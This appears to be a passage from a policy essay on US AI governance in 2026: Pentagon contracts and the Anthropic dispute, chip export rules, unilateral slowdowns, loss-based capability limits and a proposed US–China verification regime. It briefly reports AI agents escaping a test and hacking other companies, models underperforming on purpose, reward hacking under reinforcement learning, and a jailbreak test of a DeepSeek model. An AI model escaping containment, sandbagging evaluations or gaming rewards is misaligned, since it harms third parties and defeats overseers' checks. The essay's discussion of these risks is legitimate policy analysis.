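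Chips are easier to count, since each hour of a chip's work can be logged under a single label. But the choice of label affects any rule on compute shares. The Pentagon is an outside customer, so under the 70/25/5 rule a company could meet part of its customer minimum by running military cyber operations. This would still serve the minimum's purpose of keeping those chips out of capability research, unless the military used them to develop its own AI. A regulator would need to label military work separately and find out what it involved, which secrecy would make difficult.

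### What each side gets from the contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting".

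Much of what the companies and the Pentagon exchange is information, which appears in neither side's budget. The companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models may do, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises. In return they may receive test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. A February 2026 amendment also lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands. According to Defense Daily's *DoD AI Office Awards Frontier AI Contracts For Workflow Needs*, the Pentagon expected the relationships to help the companies understand its needs, which presumably also helps them win later contracts.

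In the contracts, the Pentagon also asks the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors would serve the public better. Her objection is good, but the companies know things about unreleased models that no outsider does. The Pentagon could use their forecasts and pay someone else to check them.

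Military staff use some of these models on GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work, and the benefits so far seem uneven. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's statement that staff must run their work through AI at least once before presenting it. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, said that 20 minutes with it could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email. These are two anonymous opinions, but the second suggests that the Pentagon could gain more from better software around the models than from better models.

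The direct payments matter little to a company of Anthropic's size. Its two-year agreement was worth at most $200 million, or about $100 million a year, which is 0.3 percent of revenue at its early 2026 rate. Anthropic had much more business at stake with the military's other suppliers, many of which also used Claude.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic had accepted a good deal of military work before the dispute began. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop a forbidden use.

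In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI services contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

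Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not agree within three days. That label is meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

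Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models, leaving only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a danger. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

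On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that the other two judges had seemed sceptical of Anthropic's case at a hearing in May.

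On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Vincent (October 2026) reports that seventeen former US officials filed a legal brief supporting the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can apparently keep Anthropic out of its own procurement but cannot make contractors cut unrelated ties with the company.

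### What the limits cost

The government has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, writes that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Officers in a crisis should not have to wonder whether a planned operation breaks a software licence. But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from someone else, and it soon did. By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who told Vincent and other reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake in any case.

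The two limits could have been very expensive for Anthropic, which told Lin's court that the government's measures, if reinstated in full, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be more than twice the estimated yearly cost of its labelled safety compute. The lost profit could be smaller, since Anthropic could have sold some of the freed compute to others. Still, a company's largest sacrifice for safety may be a sale it refuses to make, which a count of research spending would not include.

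Rivals can also reduce what such a sacrifice achieves. OpenAI reportedly completed an agreement for classified work on the day of Trump's order, and Google and xAI soon reached theirs. OpenAI says its agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, so the industry did not simply abandon the limits. Outsiders can't judge how strong OpenAI's limits are, because the government redacted the whole section on oversight. The Intercept also received two documents in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise its model's refusals. Both sides said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such term.

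A limit written into law would bind every supplier and would not depend on one company's willingness to lose business. It would also answer the Pentagon's complaint that a private company was deciding what the military may do.

### Selling chips or withholding them

The same chip can be used to run a shop's website or to plan an air strike, and its maker may not know which. Governments therefore tend to control all sales of advanced chips to a rival instead of trying to separate civilian from military uses. Whether to sell is also a decision about allocation, because the US bloc can't use a chip that goes to China.

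Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis in which the Chinese company Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Suppose, then, that the US bloc makes 100 units of chips a year and China makes 4:

| Policy | US bloc | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | 100 | 4 | 25 to 1 |
| Sell 10 units from existing supply | 90 | 14 | 6.4 to 1 |
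| Make and sell 10 extra units | 100 | 14 | 7.1 to 1 |
| No sales, and China doubles its output | 100 | 8 | 12.5 to 1 |

Most of the change in the ratio comes from what China gains. A promise that exports won't delay American orders therefore protects American customers but does little to preserve the lead. The last row shows that withholding chips can leave China with fewer chips than selling them would, even if it speeds up China's industry. In this example, China would have to raise its output by 10 units, from 4 to 14, before the policy backfired.

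That comparison covers one year, and the case for selling is stronger over a longer period. Exports bring in money that American chipmakers can spend on better designs. They also give the United States leverage, because it can cut off a rival that relies on imports in a crisis. Chinese factories would keep producing regardless of what Washington did, and once China had enough of them, the United States could no longer restrict its supply.

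Both benefits depend on conditions that may not hold. Sales to China add little revenue when other customers would buy every chip Nvidia can make. And they create dependence only if they slow China's efforts to make its own chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who wants American chips but dismisses the idea that importing them would slow China's move towards self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, China would use the imports to keep up while it developed replacements.

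Anthropic uses a similar argument to deny that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Beijing launched its main industrial programmes years before the controls began, and it still can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or produce enough high-speed memory. The timing of the programmes shows that China would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway, but it doesn't rule out that the controls added urgency or money. The difficulty of making the machines is better evidence, since it limits how fast China can progress however much it spends.

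### US policy in 2026

The United States both loosened and tightened its controls during 2026. In January the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200, which was powerful but no longer Nvidia's best, and began to consider applications case by case. A seller could ship China at most half as many of each chip as it had sold to American customers, and had to certify that the exports would not delay American orders. The government also charged a tariff of a quarter of the chips' value. It was trying to earn money from older chips while keeping the newest ones from China.

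But a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it, by renting it over the internet from a data centre in another country. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule without new legislation, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute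 to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

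The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips in each of 20 unconnected centres. It could use them to serve customers or run small experiments, but probably not to train one large model, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly. The rule should therefore hinder training new models more than using existing ones.

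Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

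The November rule also formally abolished most of a 2025 regulation that would have restricted exports of model weights. Little changed in practice, because the government had already said it would not enforce that regulation. But a rival that obtains a model's weights gets much of the benefit of the chips that trained it.

### Anthropic's case for a lead in compute

Anthropic argues that democracies should keep the strongest AI out of the hands of the Chinese Communist Party, which could use it to automate repression and strengthen its army. It thinks compute is the best way to do this, because Chinese companies have excellent researchers but too few chips. More chips also allow more experiments, so an advantage in compute leads to better algorithms.

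The company describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has stopped smuggling, closed off remote access and prevented Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models (distillation). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set rules for AI. In the other, the United States has not closed these gaps, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster across its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

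A close race leaves companies less time for safety testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate them. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

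The two scenarios leave out some awkward possibilities. China might catch up despite tighter American chip controls, through better algorithms or its own chips. American companies might use a two-year lead to race each other, as in the models of company competition discussed earlier, since chip controls don't require anyone to use the lead for caution. A trailing government might also respond to a growing lead with sabotage.

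Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy, because it competes with Chinese AI companies for customers and with every other buyer for scarce chips. This is a reason to look for support from people who would not profit from the policy, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong. Khlaaf complains more generally that AI companies' forecasts emphasise risks that suit them, including "a purported AI arms race".

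Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. A continuing contest makes it harder to combine the case for a lead with a plan to slow down, because the leader never reaches a point at which it can safely stop hurrying unless it decides in advance how much of a lead is enough.

### Do weaker safety rules make a state more secure?

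In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He doesn't dispute that AI matters for national security, but he argues that removing the rules harms that security because each country's attempt to get ahead leaves all of them more exposed.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safety rule delays a country's AI by a month and cuts its yearly risk of a disastrous accident from 6 to 4 percent, and that an accident in either of two countries would harm both. If both keep the rule, the yearly chance of at least one accident is about 8 percent. If only one drops it, that country gains a month on the other, and the chance rises to about 10 percent. If both drop it, neither gains on the other, and the chance is about 12 percent.

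Governments have tried to make this trade. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but it did not become law. Hegseth's later order on "any lawful use" removed suppliers' limits in the name of military strength. But governments sometimes add rules when they fear a rival. The November chip rule imposed new burdens on American exporters for the sake of security. Governments seem more willing to regulate what a rival can obtain than what their own companies can build.

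Abiri argues that speed gives only a brief advantage, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. A small difference in scores can still represent many months of work, so the figure doesn't show how long a lead lasts. Anthropic would also argue that China kept up through smuggled chips and distillation, which governments could stop. If AI does spread within months, a country's own safety rules protect it less, because criminals can use a foreign model that has no safeguards. The rules would then need to cover other countries too, or protect the likely targets.

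He also denies that regulation slows innovation much. Some of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, including a review that found they generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is reasonable support for requiring companies to test their models or report accidents, but it is little help in judging a rule such as 70/25/5, which is meant to slow capability research.

His claim about security is most convincing for dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. If laboratories that make DNA to order must screen requests for dangerous sequences, terrorists will find it harder to build a biological weapon, whichever country has the best model. Removing that rule would bring no meaningful advantage over China. Nor would removing protections against the theft of model weights, since they help preserve a lead.

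Abiri's conclusion that states lose security by deregulating is weaker for rules that cause real delay. A government that thinks its rival will ignore all restraint could accept everything he says about shared danger and still prefer an extra month. He is right that the month is worth less than it looks if the rival deregulates too. But his conclusion holds only for rules whose protection is worth more than the time they take, which has to be judged one rule at a time.

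## Deciding how far one side can slow down alone

A government that slows its own AI companies gives up some of its lead but gives safety researchers more time before the next dangerous model. It can do this without falling behind only while it still has some lead. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that American models were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei gives a similar range, writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Both are informed judgements, and neither comes with a calculation that others could check.

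### Why a halt would slow China too

If American companies halted, Chinese companies would need longer than the present lead to catch up, because they make part of their progress by copying. They train models on the answers of American ones, use algorithms that American researchers discovered, and may steal what they can't imitate. After a halt, they would eventually run out of American work to copy and have to rely on their own research.

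The AI Futures Project's two figures imply a rough size for this effect. Suppose China is six months behind and both sides are advancing at the same speed. If the Americans stopped and China took 12 months to catch up, it would be moving at half its former speed, so copying must have supplied the other half. If catching up still took 12 months, copying would account for two-thirds of China's former speed with a four-month gap and one-third with an eight-month gap.

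Chinese companies could still copy from existing American models after the halt, though. If Chinese research alone runs at half the American speed, and the help from copying shrinks in proportion to the gap, China would catch up in about eight months instead of twelve. A government that plans on a full year might therefore run out of time.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for a year or so at most, and should speed up again if China is about to take the lead. It also hopes China might slow down in response, since Beijing has its own reasons to want safe AI.

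### Spending a 12-month lead

Suppose a bloc could finish a dangerous model today, and its rival would need 12 months to build an equal one by itself. The first bloc is deciding whether to wait 3 months or 11.

| Delay and security | Bloc has the model | Rival has the model | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, good security | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| 11 months, good security | Month 11 | Month 12 | 1 month |
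| 3 months, model stolen at once | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |
| 11 months, model stolen at once | Month 11 | Month 11 | None |

Suppose the bloc's model would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the bloc finished it today, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A 3-month delay cuts the risk to 15 percent, and an 11-month delay cuts it to 6 percent. If the bloc has good security and is certain that its lead is 12 months, the longer delay looks better.

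No government could be that certain. If the lead is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 months, an 11-month delay has a one-in-three chance of letting the rival finish first. Suppose a rival that finished first would run a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. The overall risk with the 11-month delay is then about 18 percent, which is worse than the 15 percent for the short delay. A 7-month delay has a lower risk than either, at 10 percent, because it ends before the lead runs out even in the shortest case. These figures leave out the danger from the rival's model if it arrives after the bloc's, and what the bloc could do with a longer remaining lead, such as using its own model to strengthen its defences.

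If the rival steals the model at once, the bloc gains no lead by hurrying. Finishing in month 3 only gives the rival the model nine months before it could have built one. A bloc with poor security therefore loses less from a long delay, and the best use of that time is to repair the security. If the repairs take six months, a bloc that waits for them has the model in month 6 and keeps a six-month lead.

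Instant theft is an extreme assumption, and even a rival that stole the model would need chips to run it. If the rival had only a small fraction of the bloc's compute, it could run far fewer copies of the model, so the bloc would keep some advantage.

### What common safety rules cost

Most safety rules that legislatures have considered would use up far less than three months. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that they would set the United States back only 1 to 2 percent in the race. He is referring to bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report bad results and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

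Alexander starts with the cost of testing. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar work, have yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million, and he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. Training a future model might cost at least $25 billion, so testing would add about 0.1 percent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He expects the next demands to be outside audits and technology that reveals where chips are, and allows another 1 percent for them. If the United States has ten times China's compute, losing 2 percent leaves it with the equivalent of 9.8 times.

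Alexander also thinks that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years of progress. If every doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, a fall from 10 to 9.8 shortens the United States' lead by three to six days. Even if a tenfold advantage were worth only six months, the lead would shrink by less than two days.

Other assumptions matter more. Money is a poor measure of a rule that makes companies wait. If each company had to hold a model back for 30 days while officials read its test results, the rule would cost almost nothing but cause a delay several times longer than Alexander's estimate. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. The same $25 million is 0.1 percent of a $25 billion training run but 2.5 percent of a $1 billion one, which is a good reason for these bills to cover only the largest companies.

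Alexander's weakest assumption, made in 2025, is that later demands would stay modest. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. By Alexander's own conversion, a rule that halved a company's useful compute would set it back three and a half to seven months. A rule that took nine-tenths of the compute from capability research, as the 70/25/5 rule does, would use up the whole tenfold advantage. He accepts that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially may come one day. His estimate is convincing for rules on testing and reporting, but is little help in judging rules on pacing.

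Converting a compute advantage into time also helps compare safety rules with other policies. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. A fall from 10 to 2 shortens the lead, measured in time, by about 80 times as much as a fall from 10 to 9.8. If these figures are even roughly right, politicians who oppose safety tests because of China but support the chip sales have their priorities backwards.

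Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and technology for locating chips would help stop smuggling. Preventing one theft could preserve months of the lead, far more than the few days Alexander's rules would take away.

He is more worried about rules on the use of AI. He expects China to accept somewhat weaker models for years and to try to win by putting them into factories, schools and drones faster than Americans do. A 2024 Colorado law requires institutions that use AI for important decisions to check it for discrimination every year. The burden falls on thousands of hospitals, schools and small businesses, and some may decide not to use AI as a result. A surplus of chips wouldn't make up for that lost adoption.

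### The case against slowing alone

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are more cautious about slowing capability research itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They see good evidence that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much automation will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. A government that slowed its companies now might give up part of its lead to avoid a danger that does not occur.

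They also warn that without an international agreement, rules for American companies could put them at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. They argue that no policy should systematically handicap the more careful companies and countries, or create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather extend the American lead first, which would allow more time to manage the risks and give the United States more influence in negotiations.

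The worry about bad government is serious, particularly for a slowdown that officials would have to loosen or tighten in response to China. But a lead improves safety only if someone uses it. Fist and colleagues would use it only once AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Waiting that long is risky because, as the AI Futures Project points out, by the time everyone agrees that models have reached a dangerous milestone, the models may have passed a worse one, or the government may have changed its mind.

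Fist and colleagues recommend that American intelligence agencies set up a joint team on Chinese technology to warn leaders when Chinese AI is about to become dangerous. Any unilateral slowdown would need such a team, because the plan to speed up again if China gets close works only if somebody notices in time. Companies that had moved their chips and researchers to other work would also need time to move them back.

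Amodei falls between the two groups because he rejects a pause but wants developers to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain its rival. He supports three bills meant to restrain China. Combining these restraints with a slowdown makes sense, since anything that holds China back lets the United States slow down for longer.

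### Promises and pressure in 2026

In a policy it adopted in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, even if it had to do so alone. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Critics raised this in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

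The withdrawal is good evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, and a promise to pause doesn't restrict a company until it has to pause. A company is most likely to abandon such a promise when it thinks it may soon have to pause and its rivals won't. Pressure may not be the only reason, because a company could also drop the promise after finding that its tests couldn't show clearly when to pause. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders can't tell when that condition has been met.

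The employees' letter that prompted the AI Futures Project's proposals, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signers and says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the text. The letter asks only for the means to slow automated AI research if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now, which probably made it easier to sign. Even so, it weakens the claim that only people outside the labs want a way to slow down.

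A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said this had come "at a real competitive cost". So companies sometimes stop alone, at least after a serious accident.

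The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't appear to reserve any share of spending or compute for safety. The companies promised controls, outside audits and board oversight, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also mentions an internal team to check the controls and regular meetings on safety standards. None of these commitments sets a budget, and neither do the passages quoted at length in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A company could keep all these promises with a small staff and an unchanged research plan.

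President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei calling it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presents it as proof that the companies are taking responsibility. The accord's most useful feature for pacing AI development is its outside auditor, who could later check compliance with a limit on compute or capability if the companies agreed on one.

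Investors put pressure on AI companies not to slow down. Mills notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they can justify only with steadily better models. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Anthropic went ahead with its own in November.

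### Six weeks and fourteen days

Less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

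Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The company can use the chips set aside for the run on other work in the meantime, and when the run starts in January, researchers will have better methods than they had in November.

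The figure of two or three days measures only lost speed, not what Anthropic gains by using the time well. If six weeks of security work prevented the theft of the next model, it could preserve months of the American lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability to alignment, which may matter more than the delay.

Another reader asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use the chips for later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. That is some protection, but a published record of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December would settle the question.

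Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it will not use a new model that advances the frontier for capability research until 14 days after training it. Lifland expects that following this rule throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The delay can exceed 14 days because the company waits again after each new model, and each wait slows the work on the next one.

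The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would have a larger effect. Lifland estimates this effect at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work, if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. That would use up a large part of the year that the United States might have, though Lifland considers even this much too short.

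A company that waits alone gives up some of its own lead but not its bloc's. Anthropic can lose its place among the leading American companies by waiting six weeks, but China's distance from the frontier depends on whichever of those companies is ahead. If OpenAI carries on as before, Anthropic's restraint loses the United States almost no ground to China, and the world gains very little time before someone builds the next dangerous model. Anthropic bears most of the burden of a delay that would do far more good if its competitors joined in.

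### Limits on how well models predict text

OpenAI has proposed that companies stop together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman call for agreed limits on superintelligence, with better safeguards required before each step up. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grew.

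On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested a way to measure such a limit. A pretrained model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

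OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. With natural logarithms, it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss reached about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47 percent. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50 percent.

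Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a plan in which companies would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present method of reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A limit on measured results is attractive because, unlike a cap on compute, it does not loosen when researchers find a more efficient method.

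Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token. One that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's dangerous range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

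Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's loss figures on 4 December along with several objections. One is that each company tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict, so the scores aren't comparable even if everyone counts characters. A company that wanted to stay under the limit could also choose unusually difficult code to make its model look weaker than it was. An independent evaluator with a secret set of test texts could solve both problems, and Kaplan favours evaluators who work inside the companies. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays mention no outside checks.

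His more serious objection is that pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from later training, mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. If companies had to stop pretraining at a certain loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that this may be more dangerous. A model trained to maximize a score can learn to do so in ways its developers never intended.

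Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover tests of the finished model. Companies could combine these tests with a limit on loss, so that nobody could escape the limit by moving effort from one stage of training to the next. But the tests would have the same problems as any capability index, including models that underperform on purpose.

Even a well-measured limit would hold back only the companies that accepted it. If every American company stopped at a loss of 0.70 and Chinese companies kept going, the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that China would catch up in about a year.

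## Extending the rule to both sides and checking it

If only one bloc limits its companies, the other can go on racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to the takeoff model a rival that starts six months behind and never slows down. If the leader races too, there is an 80 percent chance that one of them causes a catastrophe. If the leader alone follows the 70/25/5 rule, the chance falls to 41 percent. A ceiling on the leader's assessed risk raises the chance to 97 percent, because the leader then slows down late, when its models are most dangerous, and the rival catches up with dangerous models of its own.

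The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to slow down together. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the two states reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even under Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent, though he thinks every alternative is worse.

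### The terms of Plan A

The agreement starts with chips. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says new supply is easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Both governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed buyers and would send inspectors to the factories. They would also declare the chips they already have and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors could enter. An agreement between these two states would cover most of the world's large AI systems. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent.

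Companies would keep serving customers, whose conversations would stay private. They would have to publish their research, including model designs, training methods and safety techniques. The two governments would set a common limit on capability and raise it together, but each would still regulate its own companies.

Each side would also be able to cripple the other's computing. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from China, and Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. The United States would build its new data centres in a third country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without killing people or attacking anyone's homeland. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on weaknesses that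 data centres already have, whereas under Plan A both states would agree to build them in. The main purpose of the destruction would be to undo the growth in compute since the agreement, which would otherwise make a new race much faster than the old one.

Commerce, safety and deterrence support each other in this arrangement. Customer revenue lets the companies withstand the slowdown. Publication lets safety researchers in each bloc use the other's results, and lets inspectors compare what a company says with what its chips are doing. The threat of destruction protects the pause, which gives safety researchers time to work.

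Checking all this would cost little. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Even 1 percent of the roughly $740 billion that the four biggest technology companies plan to invest in 2026 would be only $7.4 billion. The bigger drawback is that both states would lose secrets and expose a growing part of their economies to a rival.

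### Checking each side's compute

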